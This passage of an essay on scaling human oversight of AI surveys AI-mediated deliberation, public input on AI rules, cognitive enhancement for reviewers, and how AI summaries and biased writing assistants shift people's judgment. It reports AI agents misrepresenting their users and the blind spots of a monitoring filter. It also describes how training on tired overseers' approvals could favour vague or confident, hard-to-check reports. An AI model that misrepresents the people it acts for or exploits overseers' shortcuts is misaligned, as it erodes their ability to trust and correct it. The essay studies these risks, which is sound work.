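The study had 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom. Most came from an online recruitment platform, but the researchers recruited 200 by lot to match the UK population. These 200 formed a virtual citizens' assembly and discussed nine questions in three one-hour sessions. The table gives the main comparisons.

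| Comparison | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI statement against a human mediator's | 439 | People preferred the AI's 56% of the time |
| Revised statement against the original | 1,692 | People preferred the revised one 64% to 68% of the time |
| Reading each other's opinions, with no mediator | 372 | Groups became no more united |
| Virtual assembly | 200 | Groups became more united, as in the main experiments |

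The human mediators were amateurs who received some training and a bonus for writing the preferred statement. The comparison used only first drafts, so it doesn't show how the AI would compare with a professional who could also revise. The AI's speed may matter more than the 56%, since it wrote statements in seconds and the human mediators took several minutes.

In one set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority, but the AI's statements still reflected minority opinions. Minorities made up 29% of group members on average, and by the researchers' measure their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

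Some opinions in the virtual assembly moved the same way across groups. Support for reducing the number of people in prison, for example, rose from 60% to 75%. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested whether groups had moved towards whichever side the AI's statements favoured and found no statistically significant link. But the estimate pointed in that direction, so the test can't rule out a modest influence.

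The virtual assembly used 600 hours of people's time on nine questions, or 67 hours per question. That is about a quarter of the time the Belgian panel used for each message. If AI output doubled every six months, this saving would offset about a year of growth. The comparison overstates the saving from AI, because the virtual assembly had no experts or fact-finding, and its groups of five worked separately. About 40 groups each produced a statement on every question, and someone would still have had to combine those into one policy.

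### Is agreement the right goal?

Volpe (2025) doubts that an AI should optimise for consensus. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe points out that Habermas himself didn't want people to steer discussion towards consensus. Oleart and Palomo Hernández object that treating political conflict as a technical problem depoliticises it and bypasses the organisations that usually represent people.

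The developers reply that a group statement can record that members agree on one point and disagree on another, and that people can endorse it as a fair account of their disagreement. But the system learned from people's approval, and a vague statement may win more approval than one that describes the real conflict. Approval also doesn't show that a group understood the facts. The Habermas Machine doesn't check claims, so if all five members believe something false, the statement may repeat it.

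Members of an ordinary panel also get to know each other, and the trust this builds may help them accept a decision they voted against. Tessler, Evans and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether agreements reached through an AI need that kind of trust to last. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a later study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. If sceptics decline to join, the panel no longer represents the population, even if the lottery used to select it was fair.

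### Polis and AI summaries

Polis, an online platform for large consultations, lets people submit short statements and vote on each other's. It has no reply button, which prevents many quarrels. Its software groups people who vote alike and shows where the groups agree and differ.

Polis can also score a statement by multiplying its approval rates in the different groups. Suppose one group has 900 people and another has 100:

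| | Approval in the large group | In the small group | Overall approval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 90% | 20% | 83% | 0.18 |
| Statement B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

Statement A wins a simple vote, but B has the higher score because, as Community Notes also requires, both groups support it.

Votes don't show why people agree or disagree. A language model could read thousands of comments and summarise the reasons. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, cite research on Polis that describes such summaries as promising but risky, because they could misrepresent people and give too much power to whoever interprets the results. Summaries are also harder to check than vote counts, because checking them means going back to the comments.

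*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that AI summaries represent minority opinions somewhat less well. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions about topics such as tipping and tariffs. Another 4,500 people wrote their own opinions and rated how well AI summaries represented those opinions, how informative and neutral the summaries were, and how useful they would be for policy. The researchers then trained a small AI judge on these ratings and used it to score summaries by 18 language models.

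The models' average scores ranged from 0.550 to 0.622 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 3.4 to 4.0 on the five-point scale that people used. Scores improved with the number of opinions given to the models, up to about 100, and then levelled off.

To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. On tariffs, the summaries were less representative of people who said yes than of everyone else, by up to 0.08, or about 0.6 points on the five-point scale. On how AI was changing people's lives, the gap was about 0.02. When the researchers instead used software to find unusual opinions, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Random groups of the same size differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the result.

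These gaps are averages, so they could mean that the summaries blurred most minority views a little or left a few out completely. The AI judge's scores correlated moderately with people's ratings, at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. Some people who thought they were in a minority had quite ordinary views, such as one who wrote that it was too early to tell what tariffs would do.

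People can still check a summary of this size. A thousand opinions of 65 words each, the average length in the Habermas Machine experiments, would take about four hours and 20 minutes to read. Reading 100,000 would take 433 hours, but each participant could check in a minute or two whether the summary included her own view, however many people took part. These checks wouldn't reveal opinions the AI had invented, because no participant knows what all the others wrote.

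### More participants or more questions?

Enríquez and colleagues argue that AI can make deliberation possible on a much larger scale. It can ask people questions that make them reflect, summarise thousands of contributions and keep discussions civil. Today, trained facilitators do much of this work. If AI did it, each extra participant would add a little to the computing bill but wouldn't require more staff.

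They want AI to help people learn, express themselves and understand each other, but not to reach conclusions for them. They prefer systems that find agreement among people's own statements over systems that write the agreement themselves. By that standard, Polis is safer than the Habermas Machine, even though people vote on what the Habermas Machine writes.

Some critics think people deliberate best face to face. Enríquez and colleagues reply that meetings can't include a whole population and that good online discussions can achieve similar results. Other critics fear that AI systems will impose their makers' values, or flood public debate with text that nobody can trace to a real person. Enríquez and colleagues answer that AI should help people speak rather than speak for them, and that the realistic alternative is social media designed to hold people's attention. They acknowledge that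 the evidence comes from carefully designed settings and doesn't show that these tools work reliably elsewhere.

Enríquez and colleagues argue mainly for including more people, which is different from settling more questions. If 6,000 people instead of 60 spend six days on a question, more people have a say, but the question takes a hundred times as much human attention. They also say that deliberation is slow by nature and that hurrying it would destroy much of its value. AI facilitators could let more small panels meet at once, but the members would still need time to think.

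Tessler, Evans and colleagues describe a similar trade-off, which the political scientist James Fishkin calls a trilemma. It is hard to include many people, treat them equally and have them think carefully all at once. A national vote includes many people and treats them equally but doesn't require much thought, while a citizen panel is careful and fair but leaves almost everyone out. They think AI could ease the trade-off, but they list several unsolved problems. The model that predicts people's rankings might be less accurate for those who write in non-standard English, which would give them less influence. People might also exaggerate their opinions to pull the result their way.

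Checking the AI is also harder in a large group. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest seating 1,000 people at 100 virtual tables of ten. The AI would write a statement of common ground for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, then for the whole group. People could inspect all 111 statements.

This could still lose a minority view. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people want an exception to the refund policy for customers in hospital. With random seating, about three-quarters of the tables would have one such person or none, so most table statements might not mention the exception. The AI would then find little mention of it at the next level. Passing along strong objections with each statement would help, but would add more text to read.

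### Sending an AI representative

Deliberation would take people much less time if AI agents could do it for them. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a public website. Each user's agent interviews the user and keeps a written memory of the user's views. It can then join discussions on its own, write an opinion, propose statements for the group and rank everyone's proposals. The user can edit any of this later. By May 2026 the site had 159 agents, which had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions.

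Of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion on the site, only 8 had ever revised one. The agents may have represented people well, or people may not have read what their agents wrote. The researchers could find out by asking a random sample of users to read their agents' opinions.

The similarity of the agents' opinions gives some reason for concern. Opinions that agents wrote from memory had an average similarity of 0.745 to others in the same discussion, where 1 means identical. Opinions written after an interview on the specific topic averaged 0.649, though there were only 33 of those. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". A longer memory of the user didn't make an agent's opinions more distinctive.

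Low and colleagues suspect that the agents were partly giving the language model's usual answer instead of their users' views. If that were true of all 36 agents in that discussion, the model would in effect have determined two-thirds of the votes. Agents that users ran themselves, probably with a wider range of models, were just as similar to each other.

The site emails each user once a week about one thing the agent has done. An AI compares the agent's actions with its memory of the user and picks the one that seems most likely to misrepresent them. This works like the filters for coding agents and has a similar blind spot. If the memory wrongly records that a user opposes tariffs, an opinion against tariffs will look correct. When a user fixes the memory, the agent's earlier opinions stay as they were.

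The agents' winning statements also tended to be vague. Two AI judges gave them average scores of 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily someone could act on them, where 2 means a general direction without specifics. Asking a single AI to write a specific statement from the same opinions raised the scores to 3.9 and 2.9. But Low and colleagues didn't ask the users whether the specific statements represented them, and the AI judges disagreed. One judge preferred the specific statements to ordinary AI summaries in 26% of comparisons, and the other in 87%.

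Ravi and colleagues also use AI to predict what people would support, but their aim is to help users practise finding compromises. Their system interviewed 90 Americans and predicted how each would respond to a proposed policy. Its accuracy averaged 82% on two policies where the researchers knew the real answers. In a trial, 44 students revised their proposals to win more predicted support. Those who could listen to the interviewees' reasons were better at acknowledging other views in their writing.

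An accuracy of 82% isn't enough to replace a close vote, though it might be good enough for practice. If 90 people are split evenly, 16 wrong predictions that all favor the same side would give a predicted result of 61 to 29.

### Letting the public write an AI's rules

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI should follow. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). Participants used Polis to vote on statements and add their own, casting more than 38,000 votes and contributing more than 1,100 statements.

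The researchers removed some statements, merged similar ones and kept those with broad support across the opinion groups. They reworded the remaining statements as 75 principles, called a constitution, and trained a model to follow it. In this kind of training, an AI uses the principles to judge which of two answers is better. About half the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's constitution and performed about as well on language and mathematics tests.

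The public supplied most of the ideas and decided which were popular. The researchers decided who could take part, which statements to exclude, how much support a statement needed and how to word the final principles. Participants could have had more control by approving the final wording, as the Belgian panel did with its statement on its last day. Even then, an AI would have decided what each principle meant in particular cases.

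The effect on Anthropic's products was much smaller. When the company released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research, about respect for disability rights, to its own constitution.

Companies also choose which questions to ask. A company that asks the public how its AI should behave may never ask whether it should build a more powerful one. In 2023, OpenAI paid ten teams to design ways for the public to influence AI. Moats and Ganguly (2025) found in *Bringing AI participation down to scale* that the project rested on several shared but rarely stated assumptions. They suggest looking outside the technology industry for other forms of participation.

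In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes that a global citizens' assembly, independent of both AI companies and national governments, decide how fast frontier AI advances. That decision could affect every new AI system, so it would be a good use of a panel's limited time. But if the assembly met for three months, about as long as the EU's budget panel, and AI output doubled every six months, output would grow by about 41% before the assembly reached a decision.

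## Could cognitive enhancement raise human capacity in time?

A citizens' assembly takes months partly because its members can read, listen and think only so fast. Cognitive enhancement would change the people themselves, using drugs, electrical stimulation, implants or genetic methods. This could leave the judgment with them, because the overseers would gain the extra ability, not an AI that advises them.

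### The case for smarter people

The best-known advocates of enhancement as a safety measure want it to help people solve harder problems rather than get through more cases. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, make this case in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think today's researchers are nowhere near solving alignment, the problem of building AI that reliably has the aims its makers intended, and can't tell a real solution from one that only looks right. They argue that an AI able to solve alignment would already be smart enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. In their view, smarter people might solve it, and would start out with ordinary human motives.

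Yudkowsky and Soares hope that researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann would notice when they were rationalising and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. With that ability, the owner of the furniture shop would know which clauses of a shipping contract she had understood and which she only thought she had. Her approval would be more reliable, though she might not read any faster.

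Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA) and writes as tsvibt, gives a more general argument in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). He argues that hardly anyone thinks making people less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI, and that it would be an odd coincidence if today's level of intelligence were the safest, so raising it would probably help. He concedes that this isn't a proof. He also argues that extra intelligence should help careful people more than reckless ones, because good outcomes take more understanding than bad ones, just as surgery takes more understanding than stabbing someone.

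Smarter people could also build dangerous AI sooner. Benson-Tilsen replies that smarter researchers would see the danger more clearly, and that warnings from many obviously smarter people would be harder to ignore. That looks optimistic, because competition can keep people working on something they know is dangerous. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that AI posed a risk of extinction, and all three companies went on building more capable systems.

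### Drugs and brain stimulation

Some people already take prescription drugs to work or study better. The usual ones are methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine, stimulants that doctors prescribe for attention disorders, and modafinil, which treats the excessive sleepiness of narcolepsy.

Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, pooled experiments on people who weren't short of sleep. Modafinil improved performance by about 0.1 standard deviations and methylphenidate by about 0.2, while dextroamphetamine had no clear effect. A gain of 0.2 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. Methylphenidate had a larger effect, about 0.4 standard deviations, on sustained attention, the ability overseers need most. But an earlier meta-analysis by Repantis and colleagues, cited in *Social Policy and Cognitive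 Enhancement*, found that methylphenidate had some effect on memory and no significant effect on attention. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019) combined 19 placebo-controlled trials and also found only a small benefit.

Modafinil works better on tired people than on rested ones. According to *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil's effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation*, the French army let its doctors prescribe the drug to sleep-deprived pilots and mechanics during the 1991 Gulf War. It might also restore some of an overseer's attention during a night shift. That would help in an emergency, but a rested colleague would do the job without the drug.

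Small gains on laboratory tests may not carry over to complicated decisions. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave 40 people aged 18 to 35 each of the three drugs and a placebo, in sessions at least a week apart. The participants then tried to fill a knapsack with the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. The puzzle is hard because the best set may leave out the most valuable item.

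People worked harder on the drugs but did slightly worse. They spent about 29 seconds longer on each attempt with methylphenidate and 19 seconds longer with dextroamphetamine. Their chance of finding the best answer didn't change significantly, but the average value of their knapsacks fell a little. Each time they moved an item, they gained less value than on the placebo, because their choices were more random. Those who were most productive on the placebo tended to drop below average on the drugs.

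The shop owner faces the same kind of puzzle when she chooses which of 4,000 decisions to review in four hours, because the decisions differ in importance and in how long they take to review. If a stimulant affected her as it affected these participants, she would put more effort into choosing but choose less systematically. The trial tested only single doses on one type of problem, though. On a dull task such as checking a long list for wrong refunds, staying alert may matter more than having a good strategy.

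Transcranial direct current stimulation, which passes a weak current through the scalp, is also available now. Some experiments have reported better memory or attention, but the results have been hard to repeat. In 2015 Horvath, Forte and Carter pooled studies of single sessions in healthy people and found no reliable effect on any of the mental abilities they examined. Other researchers objected to how they had selected and combined the studies, so the review didn't settle whether the stimulation works. But if it doubled the work an overseer could do, the effect should be clear without a meta-analysis. Benson-Tilsen, who is enthusiastic about enhancement in general, expects little from drugs or from magnetic stimulation of the brain.

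### Ten bits per second

Implants may look more promising because computers exchange data much faster than people do. Elon Musk has said that his implant company, Neuralink, exists to fix a "bandwidth problem", since fingers are too slow for communicating with AI. His plan assumes that people form thoughts faster than they can express them.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, dispute this. They estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits, or yes-or-no answers, per second. A fast typist copies 120 words a minute, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information:

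2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Slow hand movements don't seem to explain the limit. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. One record holder took in about 65 bits in 5.5 seconds of study, or 11.8 bits per second, while hardly moving. A champion who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in 4.9 bits per second. The light-sensitive cells of one eye can send more than a billion bits per second, so the brain discards nearly all of it.

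Zheng and Meister can't explain why the rate is so low. They point out that people seem to think about one thing at a time, even though the senses handle thousands of signals at once. Chess grandmasters, for example, consider possible moves one after another, although a player who could examine them all together would have a huge advantage.

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble (Zimmer, 2024). Including them would give a far higher rate. But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, and checking AI work is a conscious task.

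The figure also depends on what researchers count. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites estimates of about 39 bits per second for speech measured by its sounds and 13 for speech measured by its words. Zheng and Meister's list runs from about 5 bits per second for memorising digits up to 50 for recognising objects. So 10 bits per second is a rough order of magnitude, but even 50 is far less than a computer can send.

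Jiang (2026), *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, raises the objection that all these measurements come from people using their ordinary bodies, so they may miss a faster inner stream of plans or meanings that never reaches the hands or mouth. Jiang thinks the size of any such stream is a question for experiments, but doubts that it is thousands of times faster than behaviour, because the brain evolved to control a body that moves at a certain pace.

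A bigger problem with applying the estimate to oversight is that it measures how quickly people handle simple, well-practised tasks. A chess player who spends three minutes choosing among 32 moves produces five bits, or about 0.03 bits per second. The shop owner produces at most one bit when she spends six minutes deciding whether to approve a contract. Both are far below the limit of 10 bits per second, and a faster way to announce their decisions wouldn't help them reach it.

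### What an implant could speed up

A brain-computer interface records signals from the brain, and software translates them into text or movement. Most of the speeds below come from Zheng and Meister, and Zimmer gives the average for typists.

| Way of producing text | Words per minute |
|---|---|
| Implant, imagined handwriting (2021) | About 18 |
| Average typist | 51 |
| Implant, attempted speech (2023) | 62 |
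| Fast typist | 120 |
| Comfortable narration | 160 |

Metzger and colleagues reported a somewhat faster speech implant in 2023, at 78 words a minute. Devices that read signals through the scalp avoid surgery but have less room to improve. *Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models* calculates the limit for a system that flashes a grid of 36 symbols and detects which one the user is attending to. Each choice carries at most 5.17 bits and takes at least 1.5 seconds, which limits the system to 3.4 bits per second. A more realistic 3 seconds per choice lowers the limit to 1.7 bits per second.

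These devices can transform the life of someone who can't speak or move, and could let them work as an overseer. They offer much less to people who can talk, because even an implant that matched natural speech would only let the shop owner do what she can already do with a microphone.

The possible gain from an implant depends on the share of review time spent getting information into and out of the reviewer's brain. If that share is f and an implant eliminated it, she could judge 1 / (1 − f) times as many cases. Clicking "approve" takes perhaps two seconds of a six-minute review, so eliminating it would raise her capacity by about 0.6%. If reading took half the time and an implant made it instantaneous, her capacity would double. That assumption is very generous, because her eyes already deliver far more information than she can use, and most of the work of reading is understanding the words.

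An overseer might gain more from better information than from more information. In The Transmitter's *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'*, Meister gives the example of a driver who looks back and forth between the mirrors and the speedometer, needing a different 10 bits from each. Highlighting a clause in a contract directs a reader's attention in the same way and doesn't require surgery.

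Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, replied to Zheng and Meister in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He has a commercial interest in faster implants, but he doesn't claim that they would make people decide faster. He argues that people want to see their children's faces and move their own limbs, and that a verbal description or a robot assistant can't replace that. He jokes that if the estimate is right, our thinking may be the part of us that most needs replacing. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit.

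An implant could in principle improve thinking itself by adding connections between parts of the brain. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen guesses that this would take more than a million connections, while current implants provide fewer than 10,000. Today's electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from, so engineers can't simply insert a hundred times as many. He considers linking two people's brains more feasible, because it might need fewer connections, but he isn't sure it would make either person much better at solving problems.

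### Selecting and editing genes

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation can already pay companies to rank their embryos by a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. Benson-Tilsen cites a score that explains just over 12% of the variance in IQ, which means its correlation with IQ is about √0.12, or 0.35.

Suppose a couple has ten healthy embryos and picks the one with the highest score. The best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the middle of its group. Siblings' scores vary only about 0.71 times as widely as scores in the population, and one standard deviation of IQ is 15 points, so the expected gain is

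1.54 × 0.71 × 0.35 × 15 ≈ 6 IQ points

Six points is probably too high. Scores predict differences between siblings less well than differences across a population, partly because they pick up differences in how families raise their children. Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing among ten embryos would add about 2.5 points. Many couples have fewer than ten to choose from, and the scores are less accurate for people without European ancestry because researchers built most of them from Europeans' data. If the children later selected among their own embryos, they might gain a similar amount, but a generation takes 25 or 30 years.

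Benson-Tilsen wants much larger increases, with many people seven standard deviations above average in intelligence, a level that would occur naturally in about one person in a trillion. Laboratories might get part of the way there by repeating the selection many times in cells before making an embryo, or by editing many variants at once. He calculates that using selection to raise the score by ten standard deviations would raise intelligence by about a third as much, or 50 IQ points.

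That would put the child of average parents in roughly the top one in 2,000, which is still less than halfway to his target. The calculation also assumes that the variants' effects keep adding up far beyond any combination researchers have observed. Nobody fully knows how to put such a cell into the chemical state a healthy embryo needs, which Benson-Tilsen calls the main bottleneck.

Editing genes in adults' brains would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Benson-Tilsen estimates the largest possible gain at two or three standard deviations, and calls that optimistic. The edits would have to reach a huge number of brain cells without damaging their DNA, and many of the relevant genes have their effects during childhood.

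IQ is also only a proxy for what an overseer needs. It predicts how well people solve unfamiliar problems, but a clever person can still be careless or judge fairness poorly. An owner with 50 more IQ points might understand the maritime clause immediately and still approve the refund policy without reading it.

### How much time each route would buy

There is no agreed way to convert standard deviations of ability into the number of cases a reviewer judges. The table gives a rough comparison using the highest figure for each route. It assumes that reviewers' speeds have a standard deviation of 20% of the average, that each standard deviation of ability adds one standard deviation of speed, and that AI output doubles every six months.

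| Route | Optimistic gain | More cases judged | Time bought | When overseers could use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulant | 0.4 standard deviations | 8% | 3 weeks | Now |
| Current through the scalp | None established | 0% | None | Now |
| Implant that makes reading instant | Half the review time | 100% | 6 months | Unknown |
| Gene editing in adults | 3 standard deviations | 60% | 4 months | Unknown |
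| Choosing among ten embryos | 0.4 standard deviations | 8% | 3 weeks | In about 20 years |
| Repeated selection before birth | 3.3 standard deviations | 67% | 4 months | About 20 years after the method works |

If reviewers' speeds varied twice as widely, the figure in the last row would rise to about seven months. The delay matters more than the size of the gain. Output that doubled every six months would grow about a trillionfold in 20 years. That pace surely couldn't last so long, but even if output doubled only every two years, it would be 1,024 times as large when the first selected children were ready to work.

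The table understates what greater intelligence could do for difficult cases. A much more capable reviewer might find in an afternoon a flaw in an AI's design that ordinary reviewers might never understand, however fast they worked. A few such people could be very valuable for judging the hardest questions, such as whether a new training method is safe, but would contribute almost nothing to the millions of routine decisions.

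Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect enhanced people to win a race with AI, because even augmented researchers would need years or decades to solve alignment. They say governments would first have to stop companies from building more powerful systems. Benson-Tilsen thinks humanity probably has time to wait for enhanced children to grow up, but says delaying AI helps only if people use the delay to find a solution.

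A halt would remove most of the pressure on the people working on alignment, but not necessarily on the shop owner. If a treaty banned new models but allowed existing ones, companies could keep running more copies of them, and the amount of work to check would keep growing as long as they added computers. Enhancement could then come in time to help people check more difficult work, but too late to help them keep up with the amount of it.

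### Who would be enhanced?

Benson-Tilsen argues that enhancement would spread power more widely, but only if most people could get it. If only a few had access, they might escape the rules that the majority sets, or people who already wanted to escape those rules might seize the technology. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a "crack team" of enhanced researchers. Enhancing a small team would be quicker, but it would limit access in the way that worries Benson-Tilsen.

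Everyone else would have trouble overseeing that team. If a hundred people could judge AI designs that nobody else understood, the public would have to trust their judgment, much as people may one day have to trust an AI's. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this problem easier than aligning AI because enhanced people would have the same kind of brain and emotions as the rest of us. They still worry that enhanced people might seize power, and they suggest choosing people who are visibly altruistic, enhancing them slowly and placing them in a well-designed institution. The public could judge whether the institution followed its rules without understanding the research.

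Wide access would be expensive. Benson-Tilsen very roughly estimates that repeated selection would cost $100,000 per child. At that price, offering it for each of the roughly 3.6 million children born in the United States in a year would cost about $360 billion. The children couldn't consent, and they might not want to spend their lives checking AI systems.

### When the implant contains an AI

Implants depend on AI to interpret brain signals, so the extra ability may not all belong to the person. Jiang distinguishes what a device can detect in the brain from what its user means to express. A user may prepare an action and then cancel it, or think of a word and choose another. In Jiang's view, a decoded signal becomes communication only when the user has selected and confirmed it. More electrodes would pick up more of these half-formed thoughts, so the user would have more to confirm.

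An AI decoder can also fill in the answer it predicts the user wants to give. Suppose the owner approves 97% of the requests she sees, and the decoder has learned this. She looks at a bad contract and means to reject it, producing a brain signal that is three times as likely when she means "reject" as when she means "approve". Combining that signal with her record gives odds of 97 to 9 in favour of approval, or a 92% chance that she approves. The shop would then sign unless the decoder asked her first. The signal would have to be more than 32 times as likely under "reject" to outweigh her record.

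The decoder in this example is well calibrated and would be wrong on few of her decisions. But its mistakes would fall on the rare rejections, which are the decisions the shop needs her for. Asking her to confirm each verdict would prevent these mistakes, but it would use up some of the time the implant was supposed to save.

An implant could also contain a language model that summarised contracts and suggested verdicts. It would then be AI assistance with a faster connection, and the owner could over-rely on it just as people do with suggestions on a screen. She might find a suggestion harder to resist if it arrived without a label and felt like her own idea. Angle makes a related point about movement, warning that a paralysed person loses agency over her own body when an AI copilot controls most of her actions.

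## When does help from AI become judgment by AI?

An AI can influence what the owner thinks without an implant. Suppose she reads an AI's summary of every contract before she signs it. To know whether her own judgment made any difference, we would need to know what she would have done if the AI had taken a different view of the same facts. If she would have signed whatever it recommended, the judgment was the AI's, even if every contract was a good one.

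### How judgment moves while people still sign

An AI can set the agenda by choosing what people consider. A filter does this when it picks 40 cases out of 4,000, and a summary can do it within a single case. If the AI's summary of the sawmill contract covers only price, delivery and wood quality, the owner will probably judge the contract on those points and may never ask about injuries.

An AI also has to describe the options, and its description can change the choice. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives, one with a certain result and the other a gamble. 72% chose the certain result when the programmes were described by how many people would be saved, but only 22% did when the same programmes were described by how many would die. An AI could truthfully tell the owner either that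 a sawmill had no serious injuries in nine of the past ten years, or that a saw crushed a worker's hand there last spring.

The default is what happens if she does nothing. If the agents carry out any proposal she hasn't rejected, the AI's choice stands in the 3,960 cases a day that she doesn't reach. A default can also influence her decisions in the cases she does read, because accepting a ready-made answer takes less effort than writing her own.

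Finally, an AI can supply the reasons people later give for their decisions. When a customer asks why the shop shortened its refund period, the owner may repeat the arguments from the AI's briefing. Those arguments may be good and may have persuaded her, but she could give the same explanation if she had approved the change without thinking and reread the briefing afterwards.

All of this can happen even if the AI has no aim of its own, because any summary leaves things out and any list of options puts one of them first.

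### What opinionated writing tools do to opinions

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had set the assistant to argue either that social media is good for society or that it is bad, without telling the participants.

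People with an assistant were about twice as likely as those without one to argue its side in their posts. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said that it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Haste explains only part of the effect on the posts. People wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text, and those who spent four to six minutes on the task still shifted about two-thirds as much as the average. Only 10% of the people whose views the assistant supported, and 30% of those whose views it opposed, said that its suggestions were unbalanced.

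In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens by replaying writing sessions to 19 people, asking what they had been thinking at each step, and then analysing logs from 1,291 sessions of the earlier experiment. Writers had largely stopped asking themselves what they thought and instead asked whether they agreed with the suggestion. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but ended up writing about fake news and harassment, because the suggestions "weren't wrong". Another described suggestions as "more like a default". Some people who rejected a suggestion still wrote about its topic, because they went on to argue against it.

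The writers felt in control because they could edit anything, but they could not choose which ideas the assistant offered. On average, 31% of their text came from the AI, yet they finished only about 7.5% sooner, partly because they spent so long evaluating suggestions.

The newest follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, had 2,582 participants in two experiments on questions such as whether to abolish the death penalty. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw biased suggestions moved almost half a point towards the AI's position on a five-point scale. Even those who accepted none of the suggestions moved. About three-quarters of the people with AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that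 warning people about the bias, either before or after the task, did not reduce the shift.

In these experiments the researchers created the bias on purpose, and most companies presumably don't tell their assistants to argue one side. But a model can add a slant without being told to. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) measures the slant that several widely available models add on disputed topics when they improve or draft people's posts.

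Writing a post is also different from approving a contract. The closest evidence on decisions is an experiment by Fisher and colleagues (2025), cited in *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), in which politically biased models changed how people divided up resources as well as their opinions.

The effect of a single exposure probably fades. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), conversations with an AI initially moved people's attitudes by 12.9 percentage points, but the shift was only 1.9 points five to ten months later. An owner who signs the contract the same afternoon, though, would act before the effect had faded. She would also get new suggestions every day, and nobody has measured the effect of receiving them for years.

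### How reliance wears down the overseer

An overseer could resist some of this influence if she knew the work well enough to see what the AI had left out. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation tends to erode that knowledge. Engineers automate a task because a machine does it better than a person, then ask the person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The person gets little practice between failures, and then has to take over in the cases the machine couldn't handle.

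Bainbridge also noticed that the operators of the first automated plants had learned the process by running it by hand, and that the next generation would not have that experience. In the same way, the owner of the furniture shop may have bought timber for 20 years before she had agents, but her successor may never have negotiated with a sawmill. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, which hardly ever need a person, might need the most spending on training.

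*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the argument to AI agents and summarises it as "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who supervises an agent has to follow a long and fast-moving series of steps, so she takes shortcuts, such as trusting that the agent's plan accurately describes what it will do. Because the agent does the underlying work, she loses the skill she needs to recognise when a shortcut is unsafe.

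They add that training could make this worse. Developers often treat people's approval as a sign that an AI did well. If tired overseers approve any report that sounds confident and is easy to skim, training on their approvals will produce more reports like that, which are harder to examine critically.

Mitchell and colleagues argue against the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They say that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person is supposed to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. They also argue against the objection that better explanations would solve the problem, on the grounds that explanations can be wrong and people may accept them without checking.

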